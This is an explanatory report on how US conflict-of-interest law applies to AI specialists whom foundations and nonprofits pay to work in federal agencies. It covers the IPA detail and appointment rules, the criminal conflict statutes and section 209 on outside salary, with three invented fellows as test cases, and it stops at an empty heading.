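# Ethics rules for philanthropy-funded AI fellows and detailees in US federal agencies

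## How outside-funded AI fellows reach federal agencies

Some people who work on artificial intelligence in US federal agencies are paid by nonprofits funded by foundations and wealthy donors. They work in government offices under government supervisors, usually for a year or two. Most are fellows, recruited by an outside programme that helped them find a temporary position in government. The legal form of the position varies, from a loan of staff to a short-term federal job. Fellows paid from outside government are an awkward case for conflict-of-interest law, which is meant to keep officials' private interests out of public decisions. The arrangement has caused two public disputes, one over fellows in the White House science office whose funding traced back to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and one in 2023 over fellows linked to funders concerned with AI safety.

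A funder, which may be a foundation, a company or an individual, usually makes a grant to a sponsor, the outside organisation that employs or pays the fellow. The fellow works at a host agency, which may contribute no money. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology, began this way. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), the grant maker Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship before Horizon was a legal entity, and provided almost $3 million for the first class in 2022. Horizon pays its fellows' salaries, but the host directs and supervises all of their work, so Horizon and its funders have no say in the fellows' tasks, at least formally.

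### Why agencies take staff whom others pay

The best account of agencies' reasons for bringing in outside staff is *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. GAO interviewed officials at the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration, which handles federal property and purchasing, about assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). The act lets federal agencies exchange staff temporarily with universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits. Officials said these assignments brought in technical people they otherwise had trouble getting, and did so faster than ordinary hiring or contracting. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, used one to bring in a manager for AI programmes,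 and credited that person's work with major advances in voice recognition. Agencies mostly found people through existing professional relationships and seldom advertised.

An agency can reimburse the home organisation for all, some or none of a person's pay, and the two negotiate the split. DARPA officials told GAO that their agency's salary limits were among the biggest barriers to using the programme, and NASA officials said that some universities had no money to cover a share. A sponsor with grant money removes both problems, which is a large part of why agencies accept outside-funded fellows.

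The shortage is worse in AI than in most fields. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, less than 1 percent of AI PhD graduates enter government, because hiring is slow and pay is low. Demand has since jumped. In 2026 the White House issued an executive order and a national security memorandum that assigned AI security work to many agencies. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes these assignments office by office. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency received several central tasks after losing about a third of its staff in a year. Horizon had an incentive to stress the gap, since it was advertising a new fellowship in the same post, but a loss of that size is still strong evidence of a shortage.

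Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he thought sponsors' main role was cultural, because engineers in Silicon Valley and hiring managers in Washington come from separate worlds and fail to find each other. He also said that fellowships are not a long-term solution, since government needs permanent in-house expertise. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has its own programme, Tech Force, which has placed technologists in temporary federal posts since 2025.

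### The main programmes in 2026

The Horizon Fellowship is the programme most closely tied to AI. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, a repost of Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, lists base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and $190,000 or more for a new senior level. Each fellow also gets $17,000 in place of benefits and some money for training and relocation. Junior fellows serve six months and can go only to think tanks, so anyone the fellowship places in an agency earns at least $130,000. Agency placements last twelve months, with a possible second term. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most fellows earned $105,000 in 2023.

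Selection runs through the autumn. Fellows then train part-time and remotely from January to March, and spend April and May looking for a host. They choose which offices to pursue, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Each office decides whether to make an offer, and most fellows get more than one offer. Past hosts include the Commerce and State Departments and DARPA. A Horizon listing for the same cohort also includes the White House and the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense).

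Horizon opened a second route in the summer of 2026, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people only to executive branch offices and only for AI security work. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, lists pay of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Zwetsloot had warned in 2023 against paying so much that a fellowship attracts people who would never stay on a government salary. The new programme has a different purpose, which is to recruit experienced people, some of them former officials, who can be useful from their first day. Horizon also runs a separate fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to apply AI to science.

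The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group founded in 1945, covers a much wider range of subjects. Its placement arm, the Talent Hub, runs the Impact Fellowship. The first Impact Fellow, John Whitmer, went to the research arm of the Education Department and studied whether AI could score a national school exam, as the Federation recounts in *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*. In this program, the agency starts the process by submitting an opening, for which the Federation offers full or partial funding, according to its *People are Policy*. The Federation then screens applicants and sends finalists to the agency, which chooses among them. The Federation's *Impact Fellowship FAQ* (2023) describes a term of about a year and a single pool of grants from more than 20 philanthropic donors, which makes it difficult to tell whose money pays a given fellow.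 Most Impact Fellows at that time were independent contractors of the Federation and received an extra $2,000 a month towards health and living costs. The Talent Hub now also works with states, and the Federation's *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow* advertises a 24-month state post.

The oldest of the large programmes is the Science & Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF), which the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) started in 1973. The 2025–26 class had 148 fellows, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). AI is one subject among many. All six members of a special AI cohort went to Congress, and Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) lists a legislative AI cohort again for 2026–27. Fellows in agencies can also work on AI. The State Department's *AAAS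 Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Program* names AI and semiconductors among the topics they may cover. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, among the hosts for 2026–27.

In the executive branch, the host agency usually pays for an AAAS fellow. AAAS's *Expectations of Host Office Mentors* (2026) requires the host office to arrange funding for the fellowship before the fellow arrives. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) puts its AAAS fellows on the federal payroll as temporary employees, and under NIH's *Statement of Work*, AAAS receives only a management fee for each. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Sole Source Fellowship Services* (May 2026) gave notice that the agency planned to contract with AAAS for a fellow's services without competition. Fellows paid by the government raise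 far fewer questions about outside pay than fellows paid by a foundation.

### Fellowships that place no one in an agency

Many programmes with similar names do not place anyone in government. Some only provide training. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), run with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, offers panels, small-group sessions and meetings with hiring managers. Many past participants have gone on to the Horizon Fellowship or similar programmes. Other programmes pay for policy work done outside government. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* pays $18,000 or $24,000 for three months of full-time mentored work on briefings, research or technical guidelines.

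The Federation of American Scientists' AI safety fellows belong in this outside group. The Federation announced a class chosen from 3,700 applicants in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, published on 26 October 2026. Under the terms in its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, these fellows are part-time affiliates of the Federation who give it about five hours a week from the end of September to the end of February, for a stipend of $5,000. Each writes a policy memo and tries to persuade the officials who could act on it. The Federation's Impact Fellows, by contrast, work inside agencies, so a reporter who comes across a "Federation fellow" needs to find out which programme is meant.

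A fellowship that places nobody in an agency could still pay someone who works in government. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* makes no agency placements and pays $21,000 for three months at GovAI's own Washington office. But it may also accept people who already work in a government office, part-time and for a reduced stipend. Anyone who accepted on those terms would be an official with outside pay.

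### How many there are

No single figure covers outside-funded AI fellows. The closest official figures cover all IPA assignments. GAO found that people who came in under the IPA made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce at each of the four agencies it examined, and that fewer than 100 started at each agency in any fiscal year from 2016 to 2020. GAO had chosen those agencies as likely frequent users, so the share at a typical agency may be even lower. However, the sample excluded the National Science Foundation, whose reliance on visiting scientists GAO had reviewed separately in 2018. Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) reported 174 participants at the Army and 92 at the General Services Administration over the five years. FEDweek, which also covered the review, listed worries about conflict-of-interest restrictions among the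 reasons for the low use.

GAO could not give a reliable government-wide total because OPM's database was incomplete and probably missed many of the people on loan from outside. GAO recommended that OPM collect better data, but OPM declined, arguing that agencies mostly kept accurate records already and that new reporting requirements would discourage them from using the programme. A much older GAO review, *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970*, gave a fuller count of 3,996 agreements at 36 agencies in fiscal years 1984 to 1988, or roughly 800 a year counting both directions. Most were with colleges and universities.

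The sponsors' own figures allow only a rough estimate of how many outside-funded AI fellows work in federal agencies. A Horizon job advert from early 2026, *Senior Program Associate*, mentions more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and another 35 in the 2026 cohort, but this includes Congress and think tanks. The Federation's total of over 100 Impact Fellows since March 2021 covers subjects as varied as wildfires and housing. These figures suggest that agencies have dozens of outside-funded AI fellows at any one time, perhaps somewhat more now that the rapid response programme has begun. The number is a poor measure of influence, because some of the offices that make AI policy are tiny. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the 2026 executive order, has a few dozen staff, so a single fellow there can have considerable influence.

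### Conflicts of interest, and three invented fellows

A conflict of interest exists when an official has a private interest that could pull against the duty to decide for the public. An honest official can have one without having done anything wrong. With an outside-funded fellow, the interest may belong to whoever funds the fellowship, and it matters a great deal whether that interest is financial or a view about policy. For example, a foundation that believes the United States should sell fewer advanced chips abroad might fund a fellow who helps write the export rules. If the rules are strict, the foundation gets the policy it wants but makes no money from it. If the foundation also owns shares in a company whose profits depend on those rules, the fellow's work could make the foundation money. An ethics official can look up a shareholding and ask whether a decision would change its value.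 Policy convictions can't be measured in a comparable way, and almost everyone who takes a policy job has some.

A funder with policy goals can still affect which views an agency hears by paying for its specialists. Critics raised this concern with Horizon early on, saying that Open Philanthropy's network cared too much about long-term AI risks and too little about present harms. Zwetsloot answered that Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. Because that policy screens donors for their motives, it would not exclude a donor who has no agenda but owns a large stake in an AI company.

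Three invented people will serve to test the rules.

Fellow A works on chip export rules at the Commerce Department but remains the employee of a nonprofit, which has lent A to the department under an arrangement called a detail. The nonprofit pays A $113,000 a year, a little more than most Horizon fellows earned in 2023. The nonprofit's largest funder owns shares in an AI company.

**Fellow B** earns $260,000 a year at a research centre. The centre holds contracts with the agency that hosts B.

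**Fellow C** is on unpaid leave from an AI company and keeps unvested stock there (shares the company has promised but C does not yet fully own).

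## Step one: establish the fellow's legal status

Two fellows can do the same work in the same office on the same foundation's money and still be under different laws. If one of them is on a detail, the nonprofit may lawfully pay the salary. If the other is an ordinary federal employee, the same payment may be a crime. Someone in that office who lives on a stipend and holds no federal position may be outside the conflict-of-interest statutes altogether. "Fellow" is not a legal category, so an ethics official has to start from the paperwork that brought the person in, and take the questions in this order:

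1. Which branch of government hosts the fellow? The statutes discussed here are mainly for the executive branch, and Congress has its own rules.
2. Did a federal official appoint the fellow to a position? If so, the fellow is a federal employee, whoever provides the money.
3. If nobody did, is there a signed IPA agreement? Then the fellow is on a detail and counts as an employee for the purposes listed in the act.
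4. If there is neither, the fellow is probably not a federal employee, and the main limits are whatever the fellow agreed to in writing.
5. For anyone with an appointment or a detail, how many days will the person serve in a 365-day period? At 130 or fewer, some of the statutes apply more lightly.

### Which organisations can lend staff

Congress wrote the IPA mainly for exchanges with state and local governments, and later opened it to "other organizations", which are defined in 5 U.S.C. § 3371. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer professional advisory, research, educational, development or related services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. Federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run mainly for the government, also qualify. Ordinary companies do not qualify, so an AI developer cannot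 lend an engineer to an agency under the IPA.

A think tank that advises agencies easily fits this definition. A sponsor that mostly recruits and places people has to argue that training specialists and supplying them to agencies is itself an educational or development service to government. The definition is worded loosely enough that this seems a fair reading, but the host agency decides whether to accept it.

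Part 334 of OPM's regulations, the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, requires a nonprofit seeking certification to send the agency its articles of incorporation, bylaws, Internal Revenue Service nonprofit statement and anything else that shows it has the right kind of function. A nonprofit that the agency turns down can ask OPM to reconsider. Research centres that appear on the National Science Foundation's master list need no certification. Under OPM's current guidance to agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a certification is permanent, and other agencies can either accept it or ask for the papers again. In *Revised DOJ Order 1200.1, Chapter 1-1, Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignments*, Lauria (2023) told Justice Department offices to attach proof of certification to each request involving such an organisation.

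A new sponsor cannot get this done in advance. The Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024) says an organisation needs a candidate who is already going through the process. The Partnership is a nonprofit that ran a programme from 2021 to 2023 to help agencies bring in outsiders under the IPA.

None of the required documents has to name a donor. An agency can properly certify a sponsor, and other agencies can rely on that certification for years, without anyone learning whose money pays the fellows.

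### The 90-day rule

Both the organisation and the person have to qualify. Part 334 defines an eligible employee of an outside organisation as someone the organisation has employed for at least 90 days in a "career position". A university that lends a professor can easily meet this requirement, but it is much harder for a sponsor that recruits people in order to place them.

If Horizon put its fellows on its payroll when their training starts in January, they would pass 90 days around the beginning of April, before most of them had an offer. Showing that they hold career positions would be harder, because OPM's regulations do not define a career position at an outside employer, and a fixed-term job that exists only so that the sponsor can lend the person out does not easily fit the term. OPM's guidance excludes government staff on temporary or term appointments, and students in temporary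 posts such as research assistantships. It does not mention fixed-term staff at nonprofits, though the same reasoning would seem to cover them.

Other parts of the guidance fit badly with fellowships. The agreement should let the person return to the old job or a comparable one. Agencies should not offer permanent posts to people on assignment or use the programme to help anyone change careers, yet many fellowship organisers hope their fellows will stay in government. OPM also wants management to initiate assignments and to put the two organisations' needs ahead of the individual's wishes, but Horizon's fellows choose which offices to approach. An agency could probably meet this objection by saying that it made the offer for its own reasons.

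The safest course for a sponsor is to give the fellow an open-ended job, with real work before the placement and a real position to return to. A sponsor or funder can also look for people who already have an eligible employer and cover that employer's costs. The Partnership for Public Service describes such arrangements, in which a foundation pays some or all of the cost while the person remains employed by a home institution. Otherwise, the agency can hire the fellow directly, without using the IPA. Most of the Federation of American Scientists' Impact Fellows in 2023 were independent contractors, who would have had particular trouble with the 90-day rule because a contractor is not the sponsor's employee.

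OPM can direct an agency to end an assignment that breaks the rules. The fellow could face worse consequences than losing the placement, because the IPA is what permits a nonprofit to pay a detailee, and that permission probably does not apply if the assignment was never valid.

### The term and the written agreement

An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The Partnership for Public Service gives a minimum of six months, but neither the statute nor the regulations set one. After four continuous years, the fellow must return to the sponsor for at least 12 months before taking another assignment. A break of 60 days or less does not reset the four-year count. The cycle can then repeat, in principle indefinitely, as an overview of the act published by the American Bar Association in 2020 pointed out. The six-year lifetime cap in the regulations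 applies only to federal employees whom agencies send out.

Section 3372 of the U.S. Code also requires the agency head to decide that the work is of mutual concern and will benefit both organisations. A sponsor's interest in its fellow's work is therefore a condition of the assignment, and that interest alone is not evidence of impropriety. The conflict-of-interest statutes apply when the interest is financial.

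Section 334.106 of the regulations requires a written agreement between the agency, the sponsor and the fellow before the assignment begins. The minimum contents OPM lists include the fellow's old and new positions, the type of assignment, its goals, the split of costs, the arrangements for supervision and a statement that federal conflict-of-interest laws apply. This agreement is the most useful document for working out a fellow's legal status.

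The date on the paperwork matters too. The American Bar Association's overview describes people who start work at an agency before their assignment officially begins, and before anyone has defined their role or given them ethics training. Some agencies try to prevent this. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Details and Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Assignments* (2024) requires both a signed agreement and ethics counselling before the start date.

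Either organisation can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible, and it ends automatically if the fellow stops being the sponsor's employee. A sponsor that employs a detailee could therefore end the placement by withdrawing from the agreement or dismissing the fellow, which qualifies the assurance that sponsors have no say in a fellow's work. A sponsor could not end the job of a fellow the agency hired directly, though it could still stop any money it was providing.

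### Appointment and detail

An IPA assignment takes one of two forms, both set out in section 3374 of the U.S. Code. With an appointment, the agency hires the fellow as a temporary employee without the usual competition and pays a federal salary. The fellow is an employee of the agency for all purposes except certain retirement, life insurance and health benefits. With a detail, the fellow remains the sponsor's employee. The agency pays the fellow only if the outside salary is below the federal rate for the job, in which case it makes up the difference. It may also reimburse the sponsor.

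Nearly everyone comes on a detail rather than an appointment. Cusick (2006), then director of OGE, wrote in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*, a memo to agency ethics officials, that agencies virtually always used details for incoming staff. GAO likewise found no appointments at the agencies it reviewed. Pay is probably a large part of the reason. According to OPM, an appointee normally starts at the lowest rate for the grade, while a detailee assigned ad hoc duties keeps an outside salary.

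Agencies' labels are not always reliable. NIH's 2007 guide, *Ethics and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act*, correctly distinguishes the two forms, but its subtitle refers to "appointing" detailees. A press release announcing that an agency has "appointed" a fellow is therefore weak evidence of the fellow's legal status.

The main criminal ethics statutes apply almost equally to appointees and detailees. The American Bar Association overview goes further, concluding that there is no practical distinction between the two because the ethics rules apply equally to both. One exception affects people who own shares. An appointee who has to sell an investment to resolve a conflict of interest can sometimes get a certificate of divestiture, which defers the tax on the gain, but a detailee cannot. Cusick traced the difference to 2001, when the House passed a bill that would have made detailees eligible,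 but the final law left that provision out. A detailee with a large gain in AI stock therefore has a stronger reason than an appointee to keep the shares and stay out of matters that affect them.

### The laws that bind a detailee

A detailee counts as an employee of the agency for the purposes listed in section 3374(c)(2) of the U.S. Code.

| Law | Subject |
|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 203 and 205 | Representing others before the government, with or without pay |
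| 18 U.S.C. 207 | Contacts with the government after leaving it |
| 18 U.S.C. 208 | Working on matters that affect the fellow's own or imputed financial interests |
| 18 U.S.C. 209 | Outside pay for government work |
| 5 U.S.C. chapter 73 | Political activity, gifts and misconduct |
| 5 U.S.C. chapter 131 | The Ethics in Government Act: financial disclosure and limits on outside earned income |
| 41 U.S.C. chapter 21 | Procurement integrity |
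| 18 U.S.C. 602, 603, 606 and 607 | Political contributions |
| 18 U.S.C. 643 and 654 | Accounting for public money and misuse of others' property |
| 18 U.S.C. 1905 and 1913 | Disclosing confidential information and lobbying with appropriated money |
| 31 U.S.C. 1343, 1344 and 1349(b) | Government vehicles and aircraft |
| Federal Tort Claims Act and similar statutes | Liability for harm done on the job |

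The federal bribery statute, 18 U.S.C. 201, is not on the list, but it still covers detailees because it defines a public official to include people who act for the United States in an official function, regardless of who employs them.

The Standards of Conduct, which regulate gifts, impartiality, misuse of position and outside activities, are also missing. For years it was unclear how far they covered detailees. In December 2001 Congress added the Ethics in Government Act and the procurement integrity law to section 3374(c)(2), and OGE interpreted the addition of the Ethics in Government Act as bringing detailees under the Standards. In May 2006 Glynn (2006), in *Publication of proposed rule to clarify the status of IPA detailees*, told agencies that OGE was proposing to write this into the regulations. The final rule, the Office of Government Ethics' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees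 of the Executive Branch* (2006), added IPA detailees to the definition of "employee" from 11 September 2006. The proposal drew only two comments, both from agency ethics officials, and neither objected.

Many agencies also have supplemental ethics regulations, which can be stricter than the Standards. These apply to an appointee as they do to any other employee, but under the same 2006 rule, they bind a detailee only if they expressly cover detailees. An ethics official therefore has to check the agency's regulation before telling a detailee that, for example, its limits on holding certain stocks apply.

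The Cusick memo came out two months after the final rule and is still the main guidance on the subject. OGE referred agencies to it in a 2023 advisory. Congress has since renumbered some of the laws the memo cites. For instance, section 27 of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy Act is now chapter 21 of title 41.

#### Assignments of 130 days or fewer

For a detailee assigned for no more than 130 days in any 365, the criminal conflict statutes apply only as far as they apply to special government employees. The difference is largest for sections 203 and 205, which normally bar a detailee from representing anyone else before the government in any particular matter in which the United States has a substantial interest. For a short-term detailee, as Cusick explained, they cover only matters that involve specific parties and in which the detailee took part as an official. After 60 days of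 service, they also cover specific-party matters pending at the host agency.

Someone working five days a week reaches 130 days in six months, while someone working two days a week works 104 days in a year. The rule therefore helps a professor who keeps teaching and advises an agency part-time, but not the typical AI fellow on a full-time, twelve-month placement. Both are still banned from working on matters that affect their own financial interests.

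### Whether detailees may supervise federal staff

Published sources contradict each other on how much authority a detailee can have. The Partnership for Public Service, relying on a 2013 report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, tells agencies that detailees cannot supervise federal employees, sign documents, or issue grants or policies. The American Bar Association overview similarly describes detailees as purely advisory, and adds that appointees have no such restrictions. But OPM's 2002 guidance page, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, stated that both detailees and appointees "may exercise supervision over Federal employees".

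The contradiction comes partly from OPM. When GAO looked into it for its 2022 report, OPM's written guidance allowed supervision without qualification and did not fully reflect the advice OPM gave to agencies that asked. GAO warned that people on assignment might take personnel actions that put their agencies at risk. It recommended clearer wording, and OPM agreed. OPM's current guidance lets detailees and appointees lead projects, assign work and set milestones and deadlines. They may not give federal employees their annual ratings, discipline them or reward them.

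This is the version to follow, because OPM administers the programme and wrote the guidance after GAO pointed out the problem. It is also closer to practice than the advisory-only view. Cusick's memo gives the example of a university employee detailed to supervise a federal research project, and the American Bar Association overview itself discusses a man who directed an Air Force medical office while on an IPA assignment. The act does not ban detailees from supervising. Its one sentence on supervision concerns who oversees the detailee, which the two organisations can settle by agreement.

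Other exchange programmes expressly ban some or all supervisory work. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Ethics Guardrails for Talent Exchanges*, people on loan from companies to the Department of Homeland Security may not do managerial or supervisory work, and those in one Defense Department exchange may not supervise the department's employees.

An agency can set tighter limits than OPM's, for example by reserving signatures for permanent officials. But a detailee may do more than advise. A fellow who assigns the work on a rule and sets its deadlines can influence the rule a good deal without rating anyone's performance.

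### The other routes into government

Many outside-funded fellows are not on IPA assignments. The table compares the alternatives with the two IPA forms, mainly in terms of the five criminal conflict-of-interest statutes, 18 U.S.C. 203, 205, 207, 208 and 209.

| Route | Status | Which statutes bind | Standards of Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPA detail | Employee for listed purposes | All five, but the IPA permits the sponsor to pay | Yes |
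| IPA appointment | Employee for virtually all purposes | All five | Yes |
| Direct term hire | Employee | All five, including the ban on outside pay | Yes |
| Special government employee | Employee serving 130 days or fewer in 365 | 207 and 208; 203 and 205 in their narrower form; not 209 | Yes, with some adjustments |
| Unpaid consultant | Usually a special government employee | As for a special government employee; beyond 130 days, 203 and 205 apply in full, but 209 still does not | Yes |
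| Stipend holder who is not an employee | Outside the federal workforce | None of the five by default | Only if an agreement adopts them |
| Congressional fellow | In the legislative branch, if an employee at all | Not 208 or 209; 203 and 205 can reach legislative employees | No; House or Senate rules instead |

A direct term hire is the simplest case. The agency appoints the fellow for a fixed period and pays the salary, and the fellow has the same obligations as permanent staff. NIH's AAAS fellows and the technologists in Tech Force are hired this way. If a foundation wanted to supplement the salary, section 209 would be the first obstacle.

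Unpaid consultants are more troublesome, because an agency can give a person an official role while someone else pays them. The ban on outside pay does not apply to people who serve without government compensation, though the other conflict-of-interest rules still do. The dispute over the White House science office involved an unpaid consultant.

Stipend holders are the least regulated. A person with no appointment and no IPA agreement is generally outside the five statutes, even when working in a government building. Some programmes adopt this status on purpose. In a Department of Veterans Affairs fellowship for managers, private-sector participants count as contractors, according to the Partnership for Public Service. A careful agency would write recusal and confidentiality terms into its agreement with the stipend holder, although breaking a contract is much less serious than breaking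 a criminal statute. Relying on the label also carries some risk. If a stipend holder has regular duties, takes orders from a federal supervisor and speaks for the office, an ethics official should ask whether the person has become an employee in fact.

#### Fellows in Congress

The IPA does not cover assignments to the offices of members of Congress or congressional committees, although press coverage has sometimes described it as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows there. It applies to assignments to a "Federal agency", which section 3371 of the U.S. Code defines as an executive agency, a military department, a federal court or one of several named bodies. Those bodies include some in the legislative branch, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not member or committee offices.

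OPM can add "other similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the list, but the legislative bodies already on it are all standing organisations that serve Congress as a whole, and a senator's personal staff has little in common with them. A fellow in a senator's office is almost certainly there under the Senate's own arrangements rather than on an IPA assignment, though an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office could be on one.

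Programmes like Horizon's place people in both Congress and the executive branch in the same year, so it is easy to think, mistakenly, that the IPA covers Congress. Someone who believes this may also assume that section 208 requires a fellow on a House committee to stay out of matters affecting the sponsor's finances. Section 208 binds the executive branch, so a committee fellow's obligations depend on the House's own rules.

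### Classifying Fellows A, B and C

Fellow A is at the Commerce Department on an IPA detail. Before relying on that status, the department's ethics official should confirm that an agency has certified the nonprofit, that A had worked there for 90 days in what counts as a career position, and that all the parties signed the agreement before A started. If all three conditions are met, every provision listed in section 3374(c)(2) applies to A, along with the Standards of Conduct. The department's supplemental ethics rules apply only if they mention detailees. A works full-time for a year, so A does not qualify under the 130-day rule. The funder's shares in an AI company do not affect A's status.

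Fellow B's salary of $260,000 is well above ordinary federal pay scales, which makes a detail the obvious choice, but B's research centre must be eligible under the IPA. A centre on the National Science Foundation's list is eligible automatically, an ordinary nonprofit needs certification, and a commercial laboratory is ineligible. If the centre qualifies, B is a detailee under the same laws as A. B can lead a project at the host agency but cannot rate or discipline the federal employees on it. The centre's contracts with the agency do not disqualify B from the assignment, but they will limit what B can work on.

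Fellow C cannot come on an IPA assignment from the AI company, because the company is not an eligible organisation. Some other exchange programmes, such as those at the Defense Department, take company staff, but the usual route is a fixed-term direct hire. C is then a regular federal employee, and all five conflict statutes apply in full. If the agency needed C for only a few months, it could bring C in as a special government employee, and the ban on outside pay would not apply. C's financial interest in the company would still count under section 208. As a regular employee, C could ask for a certificate of divestiture before selling any vested shares, an option special government employees do not have.

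## Step two: check whether the outside pay is lawful

Once an ethics official knows that a fellow counts as a federal employee, the official needs to check who may pay that person. Section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take outside money as salary for government work. The ban applies even if the payer is a foundation that acts out of public spirit and wants nothing in return. An IPA detailee may still draw a salary from a sponsor, because the IPA provides for it. Any outside money for a fellow on an ordinary federal salary needs closer review.

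### What section 209 forbids

The fullest recent account of the law is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), an opinion of 3 March 2026 from the Justice Department office (OLC) whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. Following a 1978 appeals court decision, OLC divided the offence into four elements:

1. The recipient is an officer or employee of the executive branch or an independent agency.
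2. That person receives a salary, or a contribution or supplement to one.
3. The money comes from a source other than the United States government.
4. The money is compensation for the person's services as a federal employee.

Disputes are usually about the last element, since the others are easy to establish.

Section 209 applies to payers as well as recipients. Anyone who pays or adds to an official's salary commits an offence if the official could not lawfully accept the money. The payer can be an individual, a company or any other organisation, so a nonprofit sponsor and its fellow can both face fines and imprisonment.

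Section 209 is meant to keep officials from serving "two masters". It removes one source of divided loyalty whatever they work on, whereas section 208 limits what officials with a financial interest may work on. But a very broad ban would keep out people the government needs, as President Kennedy warned in 1961, the year before Congress passed the current law. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court treated that concern as a reason not to read section 209 too broadly.

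Section 209 exempts special government employees and people who serve without government pay. It also allows money from a state, county or city treasury, and it lets an employee stay in a former employer's genuine pension, health insurance or similar benefit plan.

There is an exemption for moving costs too, but few AI fellows can use it. OLC concluded in November 1978 that an employer could not reimburse a White House Fellow for temporary housing and travel, according to the Knight Institute's *Legal Permissibility of Employer Providing Certain Benefits to Employee*. The next year, Congress exempted actual relocation expenses, but only for exchange and fellowship programmes created by statute or executive order, and only for appointments of up to 365 days with short extensions. A private programme like Horizon's does not qualify, so if an agency hired a Horizon fellow directly, on a federal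 salary, a relocation payment from Horizon for taking that job would be hard to defend.

### Why a sponsor may pay a detailee

The IPA's provisions on outside pay seem contradictory. Section 3374 of the U.S. Code makes detailees subject to section 209, among other laws, but the same section is written on the assumption that their home employers will keep paying their salaries, in some cases without reimbursement.

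Pay for state and local government staff creates no conflict because section 209 exempts money from state and local treasuries. Cusick noted in the 2006 OGE memo that this includes pay from a state university. The exemption does not cover pay from private universities and nonprofits. The nearest substitute is another provision of the act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Assignments to and from States*, that treats their employees the same as state and local employees for these assignments.

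OLC informally advised OGE that section 209 does not stop a sending organisation from paying some or all of a detailee's salary. It reasoned that a ban would conflict with the IPA, which specifically permits such cost-sharing. Fellow A's nonprofit and Fellow B's research centre may therefore pay the fellows' salaries, as long as both assignments are valid.

This is weak support for such a common practice. Cusick's memo reports OLC's advice in a single sentence, without the full reasoning that a formal opinion would give. A critic could also point out that Congress has never added an exemption to section 209 for the IPA, though it added one in 2002 for a different programme. That programme, set out in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of employees from private sector organizations*, lets a company's employee on loan to an agency keep receiving the company's pay. The amendment history in OpenJurist's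 *Salary of Government officials and employees payable only by United States* shows two later changes, in 2004 and 2024, both about people on military duty.

The law on company exchanges also supports the other side. It permits the company's pay and, a few lines later, lists section 209 among the laws that bind the participant. Congress evidently saw no contradiction in applying section 209 to people whose regular salary came from outside, presumably because the ban still stops extra payments. The critic's reading of the IPA would also make details nearly useless to nonprofits, which Congress chose to include in the program.

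A prosecutor would therefore struggle to convict a detailee for taking a salary that the IPA contemplates and that the government's ethics office has treated as lawful since at least 2006. However, OLC could quietly withdraw informal advice, and a court would not have to follow it.

The permission covers only what the sending organisation pays. Cusick pointed out that a detailee cannot take a publisher's fee for something written as part of the government job. By the same logic, a second foundation could not pay the detailee a bonus for good work at the agency.

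### When the sponsor's money comes from a funder

The IPA does not make its permission depend on where the sending organisation gets its money. Private universities pay professors out of tuition, gifts and grants, and many nonprofits could not pay anyone without donors. The wording of section 209 supports the same conclusion. Its ban on payers could extend to a foundation that contributes to an official's salary through a sponsor, but only if it would be illegal for the official to receive the money. If the IPA allows the official to accept the salary, neither the sending nonprofit nor its funder violates section 209 by providing it.

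The answer is less certain if the sponsor is only a conduit. Suppose a foundation picks the fellow and the agency, sets the pay, and sends that exact sum through a nonprofit that has no other connection with the fellow. An ethics official could reasonably doubt that the nonprofit is the real employer, and the IPA provides for pay only from the employer. A general grant to a sponsor that chooses its own fellows is much safer. The IPA would offer no protection if the funder paid the detailee directly. The dispute over Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and the White House science office centres on indirect payments.

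### The 2026 opinion on Tech Force

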